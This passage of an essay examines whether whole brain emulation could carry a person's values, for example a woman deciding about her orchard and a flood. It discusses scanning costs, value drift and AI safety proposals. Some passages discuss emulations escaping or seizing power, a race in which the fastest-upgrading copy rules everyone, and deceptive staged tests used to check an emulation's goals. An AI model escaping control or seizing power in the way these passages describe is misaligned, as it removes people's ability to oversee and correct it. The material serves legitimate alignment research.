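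Proofreading has been the most expensive part. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading them would add $7–21 billion. In the human sample, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours at that rate, or a year's work for about 150 million people. The newest tracing software makes far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge that it has cut proofreading costs to about the level of imaging costs for samples of a cubic millimetre.

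Newer imaging methods could also help. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses, and it lets researchers label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. Some laboratories also give each neuron a molecular barcode so that software can match the pieces of a broken fibre. X-rays can image thicker blocks and so need less slicing, and in specialised laboratories they can now resolve individual synapses. Storage remains a burden because images of a whole human brain would fill more than two billion terabytes before compression.

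### Why a wiring map does not fix behaviour

A connectome shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of how they influence one another. The missing details include the types of receptor at each synapse and the ion channels in each membrane, which affect how strongly and how quickly a neuron responds. A modeller has to supply values for these, and many sets of values fit the same connectome.

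Two neurons that inhibit each other can behave differently even when their wiring is the same. Suppose both receive the same steady input. If each reacts weakly to the other, they settle at equal, middling levels of activity. If each reacts strongly, whichever starts out more active silences the other and stays on, so the pair's activity records which one was ahead.

The same problem arises with a real animal, the worm. Its map is nearly four decades old, yet Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on emulation, points out that nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. But Zanichelli and colleagues list simulated worms that reproduce a few basic behaviours inside a simulated body. Both can be true, because a model can move like a worm while its simulated neurons fire differently from the real ones.

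Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much a wiring map reveals about a network's activity. They used artificial networks so that they could know the right answer. A "teacher" network stood in for the brain, and a "student" network had the same connections but had to learn the properties of its individual neurons. When the student learned only to produce the teacher's outputs, its internal activity often differed considerably from the teacher's. When it also learned to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity tended to match the unrecorded neurons too. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, rather than on the size of the network.

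That helps people who can record from only a fraction of a brain. But the student had the right connections and the right kind of equations from the start, which no modeller of a human brain can count on. Nobody knows how many independent patterns a human life involves, and recordings of a person sitting quietly might miss the ones that matter when somebody threatens her orchard.

Ruth's preserved brain is even harder to emulate because it has no activity left to record. Her emulators would have to infer how her neurons behaved from their structure and molecules, using rules learned from other brains. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning such rules first in worms, flies and zebrafish, where researchers can map and record the same individual, but they describe the inference as unsolved. Even in these animals, the best recordings cover only about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and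 half of a worm's neurons at once. Passive recordings are often consistent with several models, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and track the effects.

Some fly models predict activity surprisingly well from wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from a connectome and trained the unknown properties until the network could detect motion. Its neurons then behaved much like the real ones in 26 earlier studies. The training worked because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, notes that researchers don't know this for most circuits in the brain. It would be especially hard to specify for values, because a modeller who knew what Ruth's circuits should compute when she weighs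 neighbours against trees would already have the answer for the county.

Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, helped build a simpler model of the whole fly brain. When he activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Wiring may be enough for a reflex like this, in which a signal passes from the senses to the muscles within a few steps. It is less likely to be enough for motives, because a hungry fly and a full one have much the same wiring but respond differently to sugar.

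A video of an "emulated fly" walking would therefore prove little by itself. The viewer would need to know which movements came from the connectome and which from software written to move the body. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten features, including cell types, plasticity and behaviour, and found that none did well on all ten. As a tougher test, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation retains what the animal learned.

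### Running the model in a body

Memory and communication between chips are now bigger obstacles than computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern chip can manage. The simulation also needs one or two terabytes of memory, but the chip they cite has only 0.288 terabytes. If the simulation is split across many chips, the connections between them become the bottleneck, because neurons constantly signal to one another.

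A human emulation would still take a lot of computing power if it needed much detail. One online commenter put the world's total computing power at about 10²² operations per second and compared it with the roadmap's table. By that estimate, all the world's computers together could emulate fewer than 10,000 people at level 4 and at most one at level 5. Whether emulation could be a practical way to consult somebody therefore depends on which of these levels it needs.

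The program also needs a body, real or simulated. People deprived of sensation or movement begin to show mental deficits within days, and there is no reason to expect an emulated person to do better. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an adequate body, which gives the brain enough of the right signals to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. They expected that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take only several hundred trillion operations per second, far fewer than emulating the brain.

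The spinal cord also learns and stores some skills, so an emulation attached to a generic cord might have to relearn how to move, much as a patient does in months of rehabilitation. Scanning Ruth's own cord would add little to the cost, because it has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, but somebody would have to remember to preserve it.

Checking the result is hard because errors can enter at every step. Sandberg has proposed testing the scan interpreters on a fake brain. Researchers would take an artificial network whose function they know, disguise it as neural tissue, generate fake scans of it, and see whether the interpreters could recover the original network. This could catch mistakes in reading the scans, but it would not reveal a biological mechanism that nobody had thought to include in the fake brain.

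The roadmap describes a personalised Turing test for a finished emulation, in which people who knew the original try to tell whether they are talking to the original or the copy. Ruth's friends would be good at judging whether the copy's jokes sounded like hers, but less useful for judging its views on the flooding, because they don't know what she would have said about it.

### What the model needs in order to carry values

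The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, may be the easiest part to emulate. It is relatively uniform, so a good model of one area makes the next easier to model. It is also easier to test, because checking whether a model can solve a puzzle is easier than checking whether it gets angry at the right times. A team might therefore have a program that reasons and talks well long before it has good models of the rest of the brain, and might be tempted to leave the rest out.

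Much of what motivates people originates below the cortex. The hypothalamus and brainstem help produce hunger, thirst, fear, sexual desire and attachment, partly in response to hormones and other signals from the body. On one influential view, the cortex learns how the world works and how to get things done, while these deeper structures mark some outcomes as good and others as bad. If so, an emulation of the cortex alone would have a person's skill at planning but lack most of the signals that shaped what she wanted.

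A cortex-only Ruth could read the flood maps, remember the day her husband planted the orchard, and explain that neighbours come first. Some of her attachments would probably survive, because the cortex keeps traces of what she has learned to care about. But she might feel no alarm at the thought of water in the village and no grief at the thought of dead trees. She might find both options equally dull and choose one for a trivial reason, such as less paperwork. If her builders had filled the gap with a crude reward signal, she could pursue whatever it rewarded. Her answers would still sound like hers, because the parts of the brain that produce fluent speech would be working.

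Nobody has built such a system, and functions are surely less neatly divided between the cortex and the rest of the brain than this. The worry is still serious because it undercuts the main reason for trusting an emulation. People expect a copied human to care about the right things because it contains whatever makes humans care, even if nobody knows what that is. If the builders leave out parts of the brain, they have to know what it is to be sure they have kept it.

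Generic parts are also an imperfect fix. Sandberg and Bostrom think a standard spinal cord might be good enough, because people with spinal injuries remain themselves. A standard hypothalamus would be riskier. If Ruth's hypothalamus had made her unusually fearful or affectionate, the emulation would have her memories but respond to them as a different person would.

Chemistry makes emulation harder still. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, affect mood and learning, and more than 200 were known in 2008. According to the roadmap, an emulation would probably have to include all their interactions, but most models still leave them out. Simulating the rest of the body's chemistry might take less computing power, since it involves perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds that mostly change slowly. The builders would still have to choose settings, such as whether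 to give Ruth the hormone levels of a healthy morning or those of the week she died, when she had bad knees and slept poorly. She might answer the county differently depending on their choice.

Some people would go further and say that the body has values of its own, since it holds its temperature steady, fights infections and repairs wounds. Even a perfect emulation would contain little information about these goals, because the brain itself contains little. Medical researchers had to discover them by studying bodies. An AI system that drives a car or performs surgery needs this knowledge as much as it needs the opinions of the passenger or patient. A dancer, for example, might want it to protect her knees before her hands.

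"Values" is a loose word for these processes, since people often override them with good reason, for example by taking a drug to lower a fever. An AI system can also learn most of what it needs to know about them from medicine and the person's health records. The body matters more directly when it is part of what a person cares about. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts". An emulation of a person like her might quickly come to want different things just because it no longer got tired or went outdoors.

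### Dalrymple's fast track

David Dalrymple, a researcher then at Oxford, proposed a quicker route in 2023. He thought that unlimited funding might make human uploads (another word for emulations) possible before 2040. His motive was AI safety. If advanced AI was coming soon, emulated researchers who ran faster than biological ones might help make it safe, and they could be easier to trust than an artificial mind. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises his talk. He later discussed the plan with Sandberg, the AI researcher Lisa Thiergart and others in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*

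The plan combines a detailed scan of a dead brain with experiments on living tissue.

1. Technicians expand the fixed brain 11 times in each direction and attach fluorescent labels to the proteins in its membranes.
2. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate the tissue one thin layer at a time, image the whole brain.
3. Other teams grow organoids, small clumps of human neurons, and record their activity before scanning them in the same way.
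4. A machine-learning system uses these pairs of recordings and scans to learn how structure determines activity. Modellers then apply what it has learned to the whole brain.

Dalrymple defends the choice of membranes and synapses with an argument about speed. People can react in a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so all other signaling must be electrical. Electrical signals need a voltage difference, which tissue can maintain only across a membrane. He concludes that the processing behind thought takes place in membranes and synapses. But their shapes alone are not enough, because the proteins in them determine how each neuron responds.

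He also worked out what the microscopes would cost. A human brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and expansion would enlarge them to 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the scan needs 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time. Finishing in ten years would take roughly 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, not including research and staff.

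X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, might reduce that to about $3 billion. They would show the sizes and shapes of synapses but very few proteins, so this option works only if modellers can predict the proteins from the shapes. To test whether they can, researchers would still have to label proteins in samples from every area of the brain. A speaker from Nectome told the same workshop that every synapse could be scanned in a year for less than $100 million. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so none of them is reliable enough to base a budget on.

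Dalrymple thought there was a 70% chance that membrane proteins would be a blocker, because chemists may be unable to label enough kinds at once. He thought there was about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's other main type of cell besides neurons, would be one. Thiergart pointed out that glia affect how neurons signal and how synapses change. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at the workshop, argued that emulation researchers had largely overlooked glia and that there are no good models of what they compute.

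Another participant was more worried about the research process. When a model doesn't match the tissue, the fault could lie in the scan, the recording, the software or some mechanism nobody has thought of. With so many adjustable numbers, a team could keep tuning a bad model until it fitted. Researchers can repeat the cycle quickly with organoids, but organoids have no behaviour to check. A worm that had learned where to find food would be a better test in this respect.

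Readers of the dialogue objected to the argument about speed. The argument may hold for snap judgments, but people also think for hours and learn over weeks, which gives slower processes time to matter. One commenter noted that some learning in *C. elegans* happens over several hours through proteins inside individual neurons. A scan of membranes and synapses could miss such learning.

Dalrymple conceded much of this. He said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form lasting memories, and might resemble the amnesic patient H.M. An emulated Ruth like this could look at the flood maps and give an answer, provided she could keep them in mind. If the county came back the next day with a compromise, she would have to start again. Her views could not develop over a month, so she would be of little use for finding out what Ruth would want after long reflection.

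Dalrymple thought such an upload might still be useful if people can break hard problems into short, independent pieces, but he was unsure that they can. He also doubted that solving learning would be enough to make AI safe, which is partly why he no longer works on uploading. The commenter who raised the worm's slow learning favored finishing the worm emulation before attempting anything larger. Dalrymple had put the same project on his list of ways to spend a first billion dollars.

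## Whether an emulation keeps the values of its original

Suppose Ruth's emulation has all her memories and drives and can still learn. On the day it starts running, it wants what she wanted, because it is the same function with the same history. Her AI system could ask it about the lower field that afternoon and have good reason to trust the answer. It is harder to say whether the answer would still be hers after the emulation had run for a year, or after someone had put it in charge of the whole valley.

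### A copy as proof that alignment is possible

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth argues that a copy of a person's brain, scanned and run at high speed, could outthink the original and still care about the same things. He offers this as a counterexample to those who doubt that anyone could align a system much cleverer than its makers, which means getting it to pursue the aims of the people it acts for. Wyeth expects that his own emulation would want to protect his family and friends, and that neither version of him would scheme against the other.

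Wyeth distinguishes a modest claim from an ambitious one. The modest claim, **weak upload sufficiency**, is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. He is confident of this, and thinks an emulation would protect its original and try to improve her life even if it became more powerful than everyone else. He makes an exception for gross incompetence, such as running the emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane.

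**Strong upload sufficiency** means that near-perfect alignment is possible. The emulation could even act purely on what the original wanted before the scan, giving its own welfare no special weight. Wyeth thinks this is approximately true of some people but not of others. He concedes that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. He also expects even a well-treated copy to drift, so it would have to keep studying the original to know what she wants now. He suspects that over a long period strong sufficiency would weaken into the weak kind, or something worse.

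The weak claim would be little help to Ruth's AI system, because an emulation that cared a little about her would keep her alive and comfortable but might still flood her orchard. For it to act on her behalf, something close to the strong claim would have to be true, and the evidence for that is mostly Wyeth's sense of how he would behave himself. His example shows that a copy can be more able than the original and share its aims, but it gives much less reason to expect that the copy would still share them after living separately. Wyeth also suspects that only an emulation could be perfectly aligned, but that claim needs a separate argument.

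### Wants with "I" in them

People want many things that involve themselves. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and he would be less satisfied if somebody else solved them. Philosophers call such a want "indexical", because what it refers to depends on who has it, as with the word "I".

Suppose the scan left Ruth alive, and she wants to prune her husband's trees herself. Her emulation wakes up with the same thought, but "herself" now refers to the emulation. If each wants to be the one who prunes, their aims compete even though their psychologies are identical. If the emulation instead wants the original Ruth to do it, their aims agree, but the emulation wants this for another person, whereas Ruth wants it for herself.

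Wyeth hopes that people can "re-center" their values on their emulations, so that a person would count her emulation's achievements as her own. He admits that this can fail when someone's values are highly indexical. A man who wants to be powerful himself may get no satisfaction from a powerful copy. At the other extreme, a completely selfless altruist might be as satisfied with an emulation of a like-minded friend as with one of himself.

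Ruth is somewhere in between. Her wish for the village to stay dry means the same thing whether she or her emulation holds it. Her attachment to the orchard depends on who planted it, and the emulation would have to decide whether a man it remembers marrying was its husband. If Ruth has died, there is less conflict because only the emulation still wants the pruning shears, but making a second copy would bring the conflict back.

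Practical arrangements could make a copy's situation worse. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considers a copy that starts from scratch while the original keeps the house, the job and the spouse, all of which the copy would remember as its own.

### How a copy and its original come apart

Ordinary **experience** is enough to separate them. In the earlier notation, Ruth and her emulation share a history h up to the scan. After it she lives through r and the emulation lives through e. Faced with the same situation s, they now give

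f(h + r, s) and f(h + e, s)

and these can differ even if the engineers copied f perfectly. Ruth might spend the spring with neighbours whose cellars had flooded while her emulation spent it reading maps. An operator could detect the drift by putting a fixed list of questions to both of them every few months, but that would not show whether the drift was a fault. Wyeth argues that people usually endorse the ways in which their values have changed. A commenter on his essay replied that this is mostly a tautology, because people judge the change by the values they ended up with.

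With emulations, somebody could ask the earlier version. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which forecasts a society of emulations, describes a sealed "safe" in which two copies talk freely and that outputs only a single yes or no. A copy of Ruth saved on the first day could enter the safe with the Ruth of a year later, hear her reasons and report whether they were persuasive. That would be a practical test of what Yudkowsky called distance, although a year's practice at argument might make the later Ruth persuasive even when she was wrong.

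**High running speed** increases how much experience can change an emulation in a given calendar time. Hanson expects a typical working emulation to run about 1,000 times faster than a human, and to become too inflexible to compete with younger minds within a few subjective centuries. At that speed, three centuries take less than four months. Ruth's emulation could become rigid between the county's letter and its deadline. The signs would be trouble learning new tasks and growing impatience with slower minds. These forecasts extrapolate far beyond any human lifespan, so nobody knows when the decline would start or whether values would shift with it. The easy precaution is to run an emulation no faster or longer than the job requires, which might be an afternoon for a question about one field.

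Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes a more thorough guard against drift. Operators would save an emulation's state and test copies of it exhaustively, with staged situations and direct observation of the software. For each job they would start a fresh copy of the approved state and delete it before its values had time to change. If the job required new knowledge, they could teach one copy and save its new state. The method works only with people who accept being deleted. It would keep Ruth's values close to what they were, but it would also stop her from changing her mind for good reasons, unless her operators approved the new state.

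A fast emulation could also suffer from **isolation**. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation without any connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, though he thought that even crude eyes and fingers might make its life worth living. Ordinary human company would help little at high speed, because an emulation running 1,000 times faster than its visitor would wait almost 17 hours for a reply that took the visitor one minute. Hanson therefore expects emulations to live in communities that run at the same speed, and sometimes to be copied as whole teams of people who work well together. This might make their distress easy to prevent, but the values of a community cut off from everyone else could still drift, and its members might not notice because they would still agree with one another.

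Mistreatment would be harder to detect. Hanson points out that torturing an emulation leaves no physical evidence, and that a thief who stole one copy could duplicate it and put millions of copies to work as slaves. A frightened emulation might say whatever stopped the pain, so the county could receive a confident answer that had nothing to do with Ruth's values. Even without torture, Wyeth thinks an emulation forced to work constantly without pay might try to escape and take over its original's life.

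Proposed protections include encryption and artificial skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in. Hanson also recommends letting emulations live, work and trade among ordinary people, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. A commenter on Wyeth's essay objected that citizens keep their rights partly because they could rise up against a government, which minds on private servers could not do. Wyeth answered that he hopes to be among the early emulations and help shape the rules, but this would do little to protect someone already on a stolen server.

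**Self-modification** could alter f itself. Operators could edit an emulation's software to get the equivalent of new drugs or brain surgery. They could try thousands of changes on identical copies and keep whichever made the copies most productive. Shulman fears that competition would force people to adopt changes that improved performance but increased the risk of insanity or altered values. The damage might go unnoticed for some time, because the modified emulation would do better on every test of skill. Wyeth would start with upgrades that don't change the mind, such as letting the emulation write ordinary software that works for reasons it understands. He doubts such tools would be enough to keep up with other kinds of AI.

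Selection can change the values of a whole population even if no individual's values change. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about being copied. She agrees to a copy whenever its life would be worth living, and lenders pay for its hardware because its wages can cover the loan. She keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept. Other lawyers who want more than that lose their jobs, and her copies come to make up a large share of the profession.

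This could happen quickly. Suppose 100 people have one faithful emulation each. Ninety-nine of them refuse to make copies, while the number of emulations of the hundredth person doubles every month. After ten months, 1,024 of the 1,123 emulations, or 91%, are of that person. A tester who compared each emulation with its original would find nothing wrong, because each one would still be faithful.

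In his later book, Hanson forecasts that most wages would go to copies of about 1,000 people, who would tend to be conscientious, religious workaholics who do not mind creating a copy in the morning and ending it by evening. The traits are guesses, but selection for people willing to be copied requires only that copying is cheap and that people differ in their willingness. Limits on copying would stop this selection if everyone obeyed them. Shulman doubts that one country could keep such limits alone, because a rival with unrestricted copying might soon have a much larger economy and army. Hanson prefers taxing emulations to banning them. The taxes would compensate people who lost their jobs but would not stop the selection.

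### Whose values get copied

Even an emulation that never drifted might be dangerous. Roger Dearnaley's *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, argues that a copied human is not necessarily aligned with humanity just because it has human values. Stalin, for example, had human desires but did not share the desires of the people he ruled. A person can also want the same sorts of things as other people without wanting what is best for them. Dearnaley remarks that wanting what is best for others is rare enough to have its own name, love. Societies still need locks and police even though most people have a conscience.

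Those restraints work because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. **Sudden power** would remove them from an emulation that could copy, speed up and upgrade itself. Ruth was a considerate neighbour, but she never had anything like a dictator's power. Her friends' memories of her and her emulation's early behaviour would both come from situations in which other people could stop her or the emulation. This is distribution shift again, but here, if power would have corrupted Ruth too, the emulation could behave badly while remaining perfectly faithful to her.

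Dearnaley expects a race in which the emulation that upgrades fastest ends up ruling everyone, including the other emulations. He would therefore ban or tightly control copying, acceleration and self-improvement. Emulations that wanted these abilities might have to give up mental privacy or accept changes that made them kinder. He would also give each original one vote and one set of rights, shared among all the copies. To enforce these rules, he wants an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest emulation. This means people could not safely use emulations to help solve the alignment problem, because they would need an aligned AI first.

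Wyeth's answer is to copy many people, starting with more than ten once the technology was well tested. He might eventually include everyone, so that the decent majority could enforce norms against the rest as people do now. This would avoid needing a superintelligent police force, but it works only if no single emulation can become more powerful than the others before they respond. Dearnaley's argument about unchecked power is stronger and has plenty of historical examples behind it, though he allows that autocrats may not be typical people. Wyeth's plan looks safer if it strictly limits the emulations' speed and copying from the beginning.

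Somebody still has to choose the first people, and every method favours certain values. Wyeth suggests selecting the early batches for philosophical competence. A commenter replied that such people are much more likely than the public to be atheists, so religious people would have reason to object. Hanson thought many of the earliest emulations might be cryonics patients, since it could be easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains. If computers were cheap by then, copies of the first few dozen people could fill nearly every kind of job. The few people who have signed up for cryonics presumably have somewhat different values from the rest of the public.

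Choosing whom to copy is much easier when the emulation has one narrow task. Ruth is the obvious person to copy for decisions about her land. But the flooding also affects the village, and its residents could reasonably ask why a copy of one landowner should have more say than they do.

### Emulation as a safety strategy

Others share Dalrymple's hope for emulated safety researchers, and want them to exist before human-level AI does. Hundreds of copies of a trusted person could check an AI system's decisions faster and more cheaply than biological people could. Wyeth imagines running emulated alignment researchers 100 times faster while governments pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. A society with emulations might also have less need for artificial minds, and more practice at policing the computers that run them.

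*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* presents the opposing argument, which is about what happens if the research gets only partway. Long before anyone could emulate a whole person, neuroscientists would know how to reproduce useful pieces of a brain, such as its learning rules. AI companies could put those pieces into systems with no human motives. If so, the research would do harm for most of its course and become valuable only near the end, which it may never reach.

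Secrecy is an unreliable solution for a project that would need many years and many specialists. It would also be hard for the researchers to copy a brain without learning how it works, because they would need models of small parts to check their progress. If they used machine learning to fill the gaps, they would probably get something capable before they got something human, since it is easier to train a system to be useful than to give it a particular person's motives, such as the drives that a cortex-only emulation would lack.

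In the discussion of the essay, a supporter of mapping connectomes accepted that even an ideal project might bring dangerous AI somewhat closer. He thought the risk was small enough to be worth taking, because researchers would probably learn important things about alignment from the maps. The author conceded that the essay's argument was very broad but largely stood by it.

The objection applies most to research on learning itself, where the danger is greatest. A wiring diagram doesn't show how neurons change as they learn, so it is of relatively little use to AI developers, but for the same reason it is a long way from an emulation. Dalrymple's uploads would have been unable to learn. Such an emulation would be safer to develop but much less useful as a researcher.

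Timing is an even bigger problem for the plan. Even the mouse brain is years from being fully mapped, so emulated researchers would probably arrive too late unless AI development slowed down for decades. This makes the case for racing to build them weak. Mapping brains can still be worthwhile for other reasons, and we might learn something about human motives from it.

### What people would owe an emulation

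An emulation may be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, as well as a source of information or labour. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explores this possibility through a story about an emulation called Emma. A company creates her in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is confused at first and becomes coherent only after millions of subjective years of trial and error.

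The company then tests whether her goals are safe. It tricks her into believing that she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her brain when it dislikes the result. It punishes unwanted thoughts with fear and stages bereavements to see whether she stays loyal. Once she behaves as intended, the company sells copies of her.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which this process plausibly wrongs her:

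- It creates her mainly for use and destroys many versions of her.
- It makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her thoughts.
- It exploits her labour, confines her, limits her abilities and denies her any political voice.

They argue that using the usual safety measures on a person would be a serious wrong. They apply this to any system with a non-negligible chance of having interests, so doubts about whether a program can feel are not enough to dismiss the problem. They don't claim that every emulation would have a life like Emma's, or that nobody could align one ethically.

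A faithful copy of Ruth would avoid some of what happens to Emma, because it would start with a coherent mind and values of its own and wouldn't need millions of years of training. But the precautions against drift would still require much of the same treatment. Shulman's staged situations work only if the emulation doesn't know they are staged, and his use of saved states requires people to delete copies regularly. An operator who guards Ruth's original values more closely may therefore have to deceive the emulation more and delete more copies of it.

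The company in the story might say that Emma's life is good on balance, especially if it gives her plenty of pleasure. Bradley and Saad borrow the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's reply that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Similarly, giving one copy a pleasant life doesn't compensate another that the company deleted. The company might instead say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise build emulations first, but if every company reasons this way, together they create the race they use as an excuse.

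Engineers might try to design an emulation that enjoys serving and gladly accepts its treatment. That would not help Emma, because she does not start out with such values, and instilling them is part of what wrongs her. It would also defeat the purpose of emulating Ruth, since an emulation redesigned to be content with everything would no longer have her preferences.

Consent is more promising in Ruth's case than in Emma's. Emma cannot consent in advance to the process that makes her able to consent, but Ruth could decide before her scan whether to accept tests, resets and deletion. Some people would sincerely accept these. Hanson compares losing a short-lived copy to forgetting a party because one was drunk. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate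 elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies.

But the emulation could change its mind once deletion was an hour away, and it is doubtful that Ruth's earlier signature should bind it. Choosing only people who would never object is another form of selection, and would favour people with unusual views about death. A milder policy is to let emulations retire. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so after answering the county, Ruth's could continue slowly and cheaply instead of being deleted that evening, though it might also ask for its land back.

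## Reading preferences out of a model of a brain

Anyone who runs Ruth's emulation has to look after it and wait for it to decide. An analyst could instead treat the model of her brain as data and compute what she valued. But the analyst would first have to separate her values from her mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about planners and rewards shows that even perfect knowledge of her behaviour is not enough to do that.

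### Three accounts of the same behaviour

Computer scientists call this kind of theorem a "no free lunch" result, because it shows that no method can produce an answer without adding assumptions. An example with two decisions shows how it works. Ruth refuses every offer to buy the orchard, and she lends her pump whenever a neighbour asks to borrow it. The reward function R gives 1 point to whatever Ruth does and 0 to the alternative. The table combines three sets of rewards with three planners, which are rules that turn rewards into actions.

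| Account of Ruth | Refuse offer | Sell | Lend pump | Keep pump | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent, with reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuses and lends whatever the rewards are |

All three accounts predict that Ruth will refuse to sell the orchard and will lend out her pump. But a capable AI system acting on her behalf would do very different things depending on which account it used. Under the first, it would keep the orchard. Under the second, it would conclude that Ruth had spent her life failing to get what she wanted, so it would sell the orchard and lock up the pump. Under the third, it would have no reason to do anything.

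Caution does not solve the problem either. Suppose rewards can range from −1 to 1. If the system refuses an offer, it could lose 2 points, the largest possible loss, because Ruth's true rewards might be −1 for refusing and 1 for selling. If it sells, it could lose just as much, because those rewards might be reversed. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which is that whatever a system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the maximum.

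More data can remove other kinds of ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of inferring rewards from behaviour, usually assumes that people choose well apart from random errors. If they do, watching someone in many different circumstances narrows down what she wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a learned reward can transfer to new environments even if the observer has not fully identified it, as long as actions had sufficiently different consequences in the environments already observed. Observing more environments doesn't help when the planner is also unknown, because the three accounts of Ruth predict the same behaviour in every environment.

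### Why simplicity does not choose between them

The second and third accounts look contrived, so a preference for simple explanations might be expected to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Any account of Ruth has to generate her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each account in the table is that shortest program with a few lines added. The indifferent planner's extra lines make it ignore the reward. The rational planner's extra lines give a point to whatever that shortest program outputs, then pick the option with the most points. All three are about as simple as an account of Ruth can be.

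A sensible account of Ruth's behaviour, in which she loves the orchard but underestimates floods, has an equally simple opposite in which she hates the orchard. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, her behaviour stays the same. The two programs differ by a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the contrived ones because it has to specify her biases in detail. In anchoring experiments, for example, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of someone's social security number changes how much they will pay for goods. A full account has to state how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, both between and within cultures. This part of the argument is only a conjecture,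 but if it is wrong, the sensible account is still only as simple as its opposite.

The result depends somewhat on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest program, but they would already have to know the sensible account.

One reader objected that preferences do make descriptions shorter. When hockey teams switch ends for the second period, it is much easier to describe what happens next if you know that each team wants to score in the other's net. This is a good reason to expect the shortest program for a person's behaviour to contain something that works like a goal. But the indifferent planner can contain that whole program, including the part that works like a goal, and still have an official reward of zero. Simplicity may help find the right program without identifying which part of it to call Ruth's values.

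### Whether seeing inside helps

A brain model contains much more than behaviour, so an analyst could check whether Ruth's brain compares options or just follows fixed rules. Armstrong doubts that this is enough. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, he describes an agent, H, in a world with three buttons. H's entire program is known: it keeps pressing the first button until somebody else presses the third, then switches to the second, and switches back when the third is pressed again.

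The program still doesn't determine which of three natural accounts of H's preferences is correct. H may want to press the first button, in which case the third button works like forced brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the third frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the third button may change which button H enjoys pressing.

Several readers replied that H, like a retractable pen, has no values. One suggested looking for agents that predict the consequences of their actions and choose the action that scores highest, as a chess program does. Armstrong said his own solution would use this idea. Being able to find such a mechanism is a real advantage of seeing inside, because it is a much better candidate for somebody's values than a reward function made up to fit her behaviour.

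The score can still be a mistake. If a chess program tries hard to keep its bishops, its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and its programmer overrated bishops. Similarly, a circuit in Ruth's brain that assigned a high value to the orchard could reflect her love for her husband or an exaggerated idea of what the land would one day sell for.

Armstrong has since suggested adding assumptions about preferences, such as that they usually change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting usually mean anger. Each assumption rules out some ways of labelling the parts of a brain. With luck, a few will be enough for a computer to work out the remaining labels, but if beliefs, biases and preferences are too entangled, even a long list of examples might not separate them.

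### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, released in 2019, is an unusually complete attempt to write such assumptions down. Ku wrote a whole procedure as a computer program, in a language based on set theory, so that a vague step would show up as missing code. Earlier work had addressed parts of the problem. Oesterheld (2016) pointed out that the usual models of agents don't define the utility function of an object inside a physical world, and proposed inferring it by Bayesian methods, which judge each candidate by how well it fits and how plausible it was to begin with.

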